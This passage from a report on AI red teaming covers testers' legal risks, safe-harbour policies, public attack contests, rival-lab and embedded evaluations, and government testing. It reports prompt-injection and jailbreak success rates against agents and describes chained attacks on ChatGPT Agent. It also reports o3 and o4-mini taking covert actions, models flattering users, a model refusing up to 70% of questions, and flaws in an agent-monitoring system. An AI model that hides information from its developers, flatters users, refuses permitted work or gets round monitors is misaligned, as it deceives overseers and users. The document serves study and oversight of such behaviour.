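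Southen lost some time and money. Other testers worry about a lawsuit or a criminal charge, and a promise that removes one of these risks may leave the others. A company can decide not to ban or sue a tester, but it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges.

### What a tester risks

An account ban is the most likely penalty, since a company can impose one without going to court. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They kept most details private to protect the researchers. Of the seven developers whose policies they compared, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had any appeals process. A ban can also end more than one project, because a researcher often needs the same account for other work.

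Fear of a ban may affect what people study. Longpre and colleagues say that researchers have a reason to choose mild attacks over dangerous ones, and that many test Meta's Llama models because they can download the weights and run them without risking a ban. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who do such research, so it leaves out anyone who gave up on doing it and can't show how common the problem is.

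A company can also sue a tester for breach of contract, since getting a chatbot to produce hate speech usually violates the company's terms of service. A few hundred odd prompts would normally do too little damage to make a suit worth the money, but a student without a lawyer may not want to rely on that.

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and the computer's owner can sue, usually after showing losses of at least $5,000 in a year. It is unclear how the Act applies to somebody who logs in normally and types a jailbreak. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant had not violated the Act when he took money to search a licence-plate database, because his job entitled him to use it.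 A tester with a valid account is in a similar position. But the court left open whether a contract can limit a person's access, so terms of service may still limit what a tester can legally do under the Act.

In February 2024 OpenAI accused the *New York Times* of hacking ChatGPT to produce evidence for its copyright lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues cite this as a sign that the legal risk is real, though OpenAI made the accusation as a defendant and was not suing the newspaper.

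Testing for child sexual abuse imagery carries its own legal risk, because a tester can't safely keep the images even as evidence of a flaw. US federal law punishes anyone who knowingly produces or possesses such images, and realistic AI-generated ones can count. A prosecutor must prove that the person knew what she had, so this isn't quite strict liability, though people often call it that. A good motive is still no defence. A researcher who asks an image generator for such a picture to test whether it refuses could therefore commit a crime if it complies, and no company's permission would make that legal. Longpre and colleagues want governments to set rules for this kind of testing, and in November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved AI developers and child-protection groups do it. Outsiders should not run these tests without such a law.

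### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

On 19 May 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice instructed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The department's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines this research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use the findings mainly to promote security or safety. Prosecutors consider both the researcher's actions and intent, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022). Someone who finds a flaw and demands money from the owner doesn't qualify, even if he calls it research.

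Before charging anyone under the Act, a prosecutor must consult the department's computer crime section. If the section advises against the charge, the prosecutor must inform the Deputy Attorney General and sometimes get approval. This makes a prosecutor unfamiliar with red teaming less likely to charge a tester by mistake. Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) explains that the policy also rules out most cases that rest only on a breach of contract.

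Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* describes the research rule as the department's long-standing informal position, so the policy may have changed researchers' confidence more than prosecutors' behaviour. The policy doesn't affect civil claims, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, so a company can still sue under the same Act. A later attorney general could withdraw the policy, and state prosecutors, who have their own hacking laws, needn't follow it.

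Its wording also fits some AI testing badly. A researcher might send a recruitment chatbot 1,000 pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name, to see whether it scores women lower. She would be testing for discrimination, which is not a security flaw in the usual sense. HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI, and its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

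I think this gap is smaller than it looks. The researcher with the CVs has a valid account and has at most broken the chatbot's terms, so the policy's part on contracts probably protects her even if its part on research doesn't. She would be at greater risk if her test also got past a technical barrier, such as a login.

Belgium has gone further than the US by changing its law, so researchers there don't have to rely on prosecutors' restraint. Since 2023 they have been able to look for vulnerabilities in a system without the owner's permission. They must mean no harm, do no more than necessary, and report promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. They can't publish a flaw without the centre's agreement. The law applies to systems in Belgium, so it offers little help with a model that runs on American servers. It also covers only vulnerabilities, so a Belgian who tests for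 bias faces much the same legal uncertainty as an American.

### Is a jailbreak a breach of copyright law?

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress passed it in 1998, largely to stop piracy of films and music, but copyright also protects software, including at least some of the software around a chatbot. Most violations lead to civil claims, though wilful violation for profit is a crime. Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions, and it has already granted one for security research. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another for research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne and other supporters asked the Office to broaden the proposed exemption to include research into other harmful output.

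The Office examined three barriers that testers described. In October 2024, it recommended refusing the exemption, mainly because it thought testers didn't need it. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted the recommendation in full.

An account password controls access to a work, so breaking into somebody else's account could violate section 1201. Opening a new account after a ban probably doesn't violate it, because the tester still enters a valid password, and most district courts have held that misusing a valid password isn't circumvention.

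Testers also complained of rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. The Office pointed out that a program that waits and tries again is obeying the limit, and said that switching between internet addresses to avoid the limit did not appear to be circumvention either.

The Office concluded that filters and safety training don't control access to a work in the way the law requires, since an almost infinite variety of prompts will get through. This reasoning matters most for jailbreaks. A jailbreak may defeat a safeguard's purpose, but the system processes it like any other prompt.

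The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, agreed about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about one kind of jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to reveal its developer's hidden instructions. The agency considered this jailbreak a form of circumvention and supported an exemption.

The two agencies also disagreed about whether section 1201 was putting researchers off. HPC and Joint Academic Researchers (2024), a joint letter from the industry group Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics, cited the many people who had signed an open letter asking for protection. The Copyright Office wanted an example of a project that the law had stopped, and nobody supplied one. That standard is hard to meet, because a project that nobody starts leaves few traces. But the examples in the record did support the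 Office's view that account bans were the real obstacle. One team left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main jailbreak study partly because repeated attempts got its accounts suspended, and an exemption from copyright law would not have reopened them.

Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, said the refusal was not a judgment on the research itself, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Office's official opinion is that ordinary jailbreaking probably doesn't violate section 1201. Courts don't have to follow that opinion, but a company that sued a tester would have to explain why the Office was wrong. The Office suggested that Congress might act, and invited researchers to bring better evidence to the next rulemaking, due in 2027.

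### Two promises a company can make

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies voluntarily make two promises to researchers. The first, a legal safe harbour, would protect anyone who does good-faith research and follows the company's disclosure rules. The company would make no claim under section 1201, treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and waive any terms of service that forbid it. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

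A company can't waive a tester's criminal liability. But the hacking offence depends on a lack of authorisation, so permission given in advance should make a prosecutor's case much weaker.

Under the second promise, a technical safe harbour, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would offer independent review of access requests, let suspended researchers appeal through a transparent process, and reinstate accounts it had penalised for good-faith work. It could not restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

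Researchers, in turn, would have to test only the systems the company listed, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also have to avoid disrupting the service, and stop and report at once if they came across other people's data.

Under the proposal, the company also must not be the only judge of good faith. In early 2024, Meta's and Anthropic's safe harbours for security research left this decision to the company's "final and sole discretion". That wording removes most of the reassurance, because a company embarrassed by a finding could decide that the researcher had acted in bad faith.

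OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, although Longpre and colleagues found the new scope ambiguous. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer with comprehensive protections. Companies continued to write safe harbours that covered only security, such as the policy IBM (2025) published the same month.

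### HackerOne's standard wording

HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a ready-made statement that its customers can adopt, on 20 January. Its definition of good faith closely follows the Justice Department's but covers any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" in an AI system. The researcher with the 1,000 pairs of CVs would clearly fit this definition. Someone who withholds findings until the company pays, or who copies a model to build a competing product, might not qualify.

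Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company gives good-faith research a limited exemption from conflicting terms of service. It promises not to sue or report the researcher, even if she bypassed technical measures, and to confirm her good faith on request if somebody else takes legal action against her. These promises cover only research that she reports to the company while its programme is active, so a researcher who tests for bias and finds none may want to report that result too.

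| Risk | Justice Department's 2022 policy | HackerOne's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Account ban | No protection | Waives some terms, but doesn't promise to keep the account open |
| Lawsuit by the company | No protection | The company promises not to sue |
| Lawsuit by another company | No protection | The company will confirm good faith on request |
| Federal hacking charge | Protects security research, but perhaps not other AI testing | The company won't report the researcher, and its permission weakens the case |
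| Charge over child sexual abuse imagery | No protection | No protection |

HackerOne's wording mostly provides the legal protection that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but not the appeals process for suspended accounts. A company would still struggle to justify banning somebody for research it had authorised.

The statement doesn't bind other companies. If a shop adopts it for a chatbot built on another firm's model, the model's developer can still enforce its own terms against a tester. GitHub, the code-hosting company, partly solves this problem in its ordinary bug bounty. Before it shares the substance of a report with another affected company, it notifies the researcher and gets that company to commit to not taking legal action against her. AI companies could copy this rule for flaws that involve a supplier, though it wouldn't help if the supplier noticed the testing first.

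HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* says that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, or withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement. These principles address the complaint about "sole discretion", but they are in HackerOne's guidance, not in the statement that companies adopt. If the two sides can't agree, HackerOne refers them to best practices and standards but doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute.

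New programmes on HackerOne get its older safe harbour for security research by default, but they have to switch on the AI version. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic, General Motors and the US Defense Department among the organisations that use its services, but it doesn't name any company that has switched on the AI version. Testers can look for the safe harbour badge on a company's programme page, then check which products the programme covers, because adopting the safe harbour statement doesn't add products to it.

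### Will attackers say they are researchers?

A legal safe harbour does little to protect attackers who claim to be researchers when a company catches them extracting forbidden material. Attackers who steal data or sell a jailbreak break the safe harbour's conduct rules and lose its protection, and a court can examine what they did afterwards. Serious attackers also tend to hide their identities, so a promise not to sue gives them little extra protection.

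Protecting accounts is riskier, because the company might have to leave an account open while someone used it to produce forbidden material. Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register first, giving their names, their institution, the key that identifies their account, their dates, and the sensitive topics they plan to test. If the company's monitoring then flagged an unregistered account, the company could suspend it. If the account was registered, the company would check that the institution was on an agreed list, that the activity matched the stated topics and dates, and that the researcher had followed the disclosure rules. If it still had doubts, it could suspend the account and contact the researcher's supervisor. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

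Registering researchers in advance leaves a company with fewer claims to check. Suppose it flags 1,000 accounts, ten of which belong to real researchers. If anyone can claim to be a researcher after being caught, the other 990 users can all do so and the claim is worthless. If the ten researchers had registered beforehand, and only five of the others had managed to register with a convincing institution and supervisor, staff would have 15 cases to examine. These numbers are invented, but most attackers probably wouldn't go to that much trouble or give an employer's name.

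A few people would pose as researchers, and someone could also steal a registered researcher's account. The harm depends on what they could get. An impostor who makes a chatbot produce insults does little harm before the company catches him, but one who obtains instructions for a biological weapon still has them after he loses his account, and no conduct rule or later review can change that. Companies are therefore right to accept only people they have vetted for that kind of test, as the biology bounties do. For tests of bias, privacy and offensive output, registration and an appeal should be enough. Longpre and colleagues themselves say that the balance between wider testing and misuse needs more empirical study.

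Registration could also exclude honest people. Longpre and colleagues propose letting universities and non-profits approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. A cautious university might then approve only its best-known staff. Even a successful appeal could take a month, and the company might change the model in the meantime. Southen helped to write the proposal, but as an artist without a university affiliation, he might have struggled to register under it. Companies could accept a record of valid flaw reports from people like him instead of an institution's approval.

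## What do outside red teams find, and on what terms do they work?

Unlike Southen, testers invited by a company rarely need to fear a ban or a lawsuit. But they have to accept the company's terms, which determine what they can see, how long they have access and what they can tell the public. The terms vary widely between security firms under contract, people in public contests, evaluation groups (mostly non-profits that study AI risks) and rival AI laboratories.

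| Who tests | What they can usually reach | Who pays | Who decides what to publish | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted specialists | Unreleased models, or the company's own computer systems | The company | Mostly the company | Days to months |
| Public competitors | Models behind a contest website | Sponsors, including AI companies | The organisers | A weekend to a few months |
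| Independent evaluators | Anything from the public product to source code and internal logs | Donors or the company | Both sides, by negotiation | Days to months |
| Rival laboratories, in the 2025 exchange | Released models, with some outer safeguards relaxed | Each laboratory pays its own staff | Each laboratory, for its own results | Weeks |

Outsiders add expertise and help make the grading of tests objective, according to OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024). The response cites a study that tested whether GPT-4 would help someone create a biological threat. Outside biosecurity specialists helped design the research tasks. OpenAI then randomly assigned half the participants to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and GPT-4. GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage, too small to be conclusive.

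### Public competitions

In August 2023 the DEF CON hacker conference held what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then. Visitors had 50 minutes at a laptop and chose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to state a falsehood or reveal a hidden credit card number. About 2,200 people held more than 17,000 conversations with models from eight developers, and judges accepted a successful attack in roughly 15% of them. The organisers published their results the following year without saying which company's model had done worst. The exercise was better at introducing people to red teaming than at measuring how safe the models were, because 50 minutes is enough time to find a common weakness but not to develop a difficult attack.

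Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing, ran a more demanding contest with UK AISI for about a month in spring 2025. Sponsors, including AI developers, put up about $170,000 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 agents in 44 invented workplaces. They tried to make the agents do things such as leak private records or carry out a forbidden transaction. More than 60,000 of their 1.8 million attempts succeeded.

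About one in thirty attempts in the contest succeeded, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If every attempt had the same independent one-in-thirty chance, an attacker would have a 29% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 97% chance in 100. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from their failures and some targets are much harder than others, but the contest results were similar. For most of the forbidden actions, attackers succeeded against most agents within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and many attacks that worked on one model also worked on others. The organisers turned the best attacks into a private test set.

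A later round concentrated on prompt injection and added the condition that the agent's reply give the user no sign of the harmful action. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, 100 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of at least one success.

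Companies have begun to report the effect of repeated attempts in their system cards, the documents they publish with new models. For the Claude Opus 4.6 card, published in February 2026, Anthropic used an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. When the model operated a computer through its screen without additional safeguards, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the attacker succeeded at least once within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases. With the safeguards on, the 200-attempt figure was 57.1%. In a more restricted coding environment, the attacker never succeeded. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, so these are not current failure rates. Still, the single-attempt figure alone would have been misleading, and the results show that an attacker's success depends heavily on what the agent is allowed to access.

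### Rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests, and they published their findings separately on 27 August.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* summarises the results of both evaluations. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were sometimes too willing to help with misuse. Models from both companies flattered their users. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models were good at following a developer's rules when a user's request conflicted with them, but less good at resisting jailbreaks when they had only their training to rely on. They usually recognised when they were unsure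 of a fact, though in one set of tests they did this partly by refusing up to 70% of the questions.

A rival brings tests that the developer hasn't seen and so hasn't trained its models to pass. It also knows how such models go wrong and doesn't depend on the developer for fees. Each company published something unflattering about itself or its products, which suggests the exercise was more than mutual praise. But the results came too late to influence a release. By the time they appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 4.1, neither of which was in the exchange.

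Competition also limits such exchanges. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms, though Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing. A laboratory that doesn't trust a competitor with ordinary commercial access is unlikely to show it an unreleased model or internal logs.

### Failures between the parts

The 2025 exchange mostly tested models in isolation. Majumdar and colleagues think most AI red teaming makes this mistake and also starts too late. They trace red teaming to Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Officers used the games to question a plan before anyone carried it out, whereas an AI red team usually receives a finished product and tries to make it misbehave.

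They propose that red teams work at seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. At the start, the team would ask whether the job needs AI at all. During data collection, the team would check whether two sets of records that are harmless separately could identify somebody when combined. Before launch, it would find out what happens if an update fails, and when the system is retired, it would ask who still holds the training data and the logs. For the shop whose chatbot reveals other customers' orders, a red team at the design stage could have asked what the chatbot would do if the shop's code fetched the wrong record.

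Majumdar and colleagues also recommend continuing to test the model itself, and using the results of each kind of testing to direct the other. For example, if testers find that a model obeys instructions hidden in documents, the company should reconsider which of its systems the model can reach. They recommend automating routine tests, watching for changes in behaviour after launch, and adding lawyers, policy staff and specialists in the product's field to the team. In systems with several agents, they want testers to look for failures that appear only when the agents interact.

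The paper contains no trial showing that such teams find more serious flaws than ordinary teams do, and it includes the caveat that methods from cybersecurity may not carry over to systems that behave unpredictably. Its plan would also cost more and have no obvious end, because a company can tell when a model has passed a fixed set of tests but not when a committee has questioned enough assumptions.

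There is stronger evidence that current tests miss problems than that the proposed remedy would fix this. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a case in which government testers found two conventional security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that at first seemed useless to an attacker. When they combined the flaws with a hijack of the agent, the attack worked about half the time. A test of the model alone would have missed the conventional flaws, and conventional security testers could have dismissed them as harmless. Anthropic's criticism of current testing is narrower. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, it argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests can miss problems that develop over a longer conversation.

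OpenAI's partnership with the security firm Hacktron is aimed at this kind of gap. Hacktron's researchers and OpenAI's engineers prioritise testing the connections between OpenAI's systems and other companies' services, according to Hacktron's chief executive (Zhang, in *Partnering with OpenAI*). OpenAI also gives the firm broader access to its most advanced models through a programme called Daybreak Red. Most red teaming tests the model itself, but Hacktron can use models to search for flaws in the systems around them.

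Hacktron came to this work through OpenAI's bug bounty, so OpenAI had already seen what it could do. According to *Harsh Jaiswal*, Hacktron's profile of one of its founders, he led research that reached OpenAI's internal code through employees' accounts on ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Hacktron's *Mohan Pedhapati* credits another founder with finding serious flaws in OpenAI's Atlas browser. These are a security firm's claims about its own staff. If the first is accurate, the researchers got in through employees' accounts and what those were connected to, which model testing leaves out. Zhang's statement mentions no fee, end date or right to publish.

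OpenAI brought in researchers from Cathedral to test its AI infrastructure alongside its own staff, according to TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*.

### From visiting evaluators to embedded ones

Independent evaluators study how a model behaves as well as whether somebody can break into it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests it ran with Apollo Research, a British evaluation group, for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. o3 did this in 13% of tests and o4-mini in 8.7%. After OpenAI trained versions of both models to read and reason about rules against such conduct before acting, the rates fell to 0.4% and 0.3%.

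That is a roughly thirtyfold reduction, but OpenAI warns that the models may have become better at recognising tests. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would produce the same figures. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said more generally in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the test settings.

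One response is to let evaluators see how the company trains, monitors and uses its models. OpenAI tried this between 21 July and 11 August 2026 with one researcher from Redwood and one from METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. They could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and OpenAI's devices never left the building. They found several flaws in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

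On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to go further by embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators should have access comparable to an employee's, so that they can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. An evaluator who only tests the finished model cannot do these things.

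Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the agreement isn't exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers too.

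By mid-October Anthropic had also given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk assessment staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Groups in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier.

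OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The terms are narrower than Anthropic's with METR.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Six researchers; Anthropic can't block publication but can remove certain kinds of information |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six researchers for four months; two public reports, with possible redactions |
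| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), including any its monitors missed | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with a longer study planned for early 2027; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will publish some findings |

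OpenAI limits Apollo to agreed questions, models and periods, and chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons, or because providing it isn't technically feasible, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it looks bad. Apollo can include what an employee tells it in a report only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

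The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four studies but argues they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves individual team members. OpenAI calls this a first phase and says longer embedded work will follow, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. So far, Anthropic has given one group roughly what it promised, while OpenAI's four studies are useful but don't amount to employee-level access.

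Even when a contract gives outside evaluators access, they also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, cautious employees may now tell evaluators less than the contract permits.

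### Too little time

Evaluators often have only days or weeks to understand systems that took a company years to build. When METR and Redwood investigated OpenAI's part in the July attack on Hugging Face, a planned two-day visit became three visits totaling six days, and they didn't receive a more complete set of transcripts until the third visit. They had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators later acknowledged that the agents' work was often incomplete or wrong.

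Longer access doesn't solve this if the team is small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people cannot audit a leading AI laboratory, and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. If a company has 10,000 records of unusual agent behaviour, ten of which reveal a serious problem, evaluators who read 500 at random have about a 60% chance of missing all ten. They can do better if they know where to look. Even so, a short visit gives good evidence of any flaw it finds, but only weak evidence that there are no flaws if it finds none.

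Companies also have a commercial reason to keep testing brief. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Mint that without hard constraints, a company can easily persuade itself to cut testing a little short to stay competitive (*The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*).

### Who decides what the public reads

AI companies have secrets to protect, since an evaluator who learns how one laboratory trains its models could take that knowledge to another. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that companies and evaluators discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams as they work, and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets but also make qualified evaluators, who are already scarce, harder to find.

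The best evidence of a risk can also be a trade secret. Between August and October, METR studied how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, a project Anthropic says is separate from embedded evaluation. METR's report of 5 November estimates that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment more than METR would like.

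Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was describing. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence it applies to. A second evaluator with the same access and no stake in the first one's conclusions could check the full version and say publicly whether it agrees.

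Readers are worse off when they don't know that information has been removed. After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that it had done so. Anthropic's later terms are better on this point, because METR can describe what kind of information was removed and say whether it agrees. Anthropic can also ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of model architecture.

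Evaluators may also soften a report without being told to. METR and Redwood said that nothing else important to their conclusions was cut from their account of the Hugging Face attack. But they admitted that when drafting and editing it, they were influenced by the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

A company could also commission several studies and publicise only the flattering ones. Announcing each study before it starts, as OpenAI did in November, makes this harder, because people can ask what happened to a report that never appears.

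### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for safety evaluations, though it says that in the long term funding should come from pooled or government sources (AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter saying that, as minimum conditions for independence, evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they evaluate and should never accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the first condition, since it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture could lose far more than its evaluation fee if it reports unfavorable findings.

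METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment from the companies, although they give it access and free use of their models, as Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Refusing payment also removes only part of the pressure on METR, because it would have little to evaluate if the laboratories stopped giving it access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

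## How do government institutes test models with the companies that build them?

Taxpayers fund the government institutes that test AI models, so the institutes don't need money from AI companies. But in the US and Britain, they can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and a developer that agrees for one model can refuse for the next.

### The American agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST said the institute would work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a move away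 from regulation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the main work, measuring how much a model could help someone with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons, stayed much the same.

CAISI later renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements cover testing before and after release. Testing before release means the company can still strengthen a safeguard or delay the launch, while later tests can target the product people use, including its web access and connected accounts.

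Developers frequently give CAISI models with some or all of their safeguards removed. Suppose testers ask an ordinary model 100 questions about attacking a power station's control system, and it refuses 95 of them. The testers have only five answers to assess. A copy that doesn't refuse would answer all 100, so they could judge how much an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where specialists can compare a model's answers with secret information. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes. But a developer's engineers may lack the clearance to see exactly what their model got right, which makes the problem harder to fix.

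By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of leading models that had not yet been released. NIST doesn't report how many tests were done before release or how many led a company to change something, so the total is evidence of a steady workload but not of how much the work achieves.

CAISI has had less steady leadership. In spring 2026 the administration pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked. *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a Head Topics summary of other reporting, says that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. It also says that the centre has a budget of $10 million a year, well below UK AISI's, and has stopped publishing its assessments. The summary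 may not be reliable in every detail. No law establishes the centre permanently, so a later administration could close it.

By late October it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and had helped Scale AI develop a chemistry test called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the test as 600 questions about chemistry knowledge that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, which generally got about half the questions right, though the best got about two-thirds. The models mostly answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn the answers to widely circulated tests.

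### One joint test, from access to repair

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI and UK AISI. The clearest example in either account is CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to the system, and CAISI used it to learn how the parts fitted together, then later attacked the released product.

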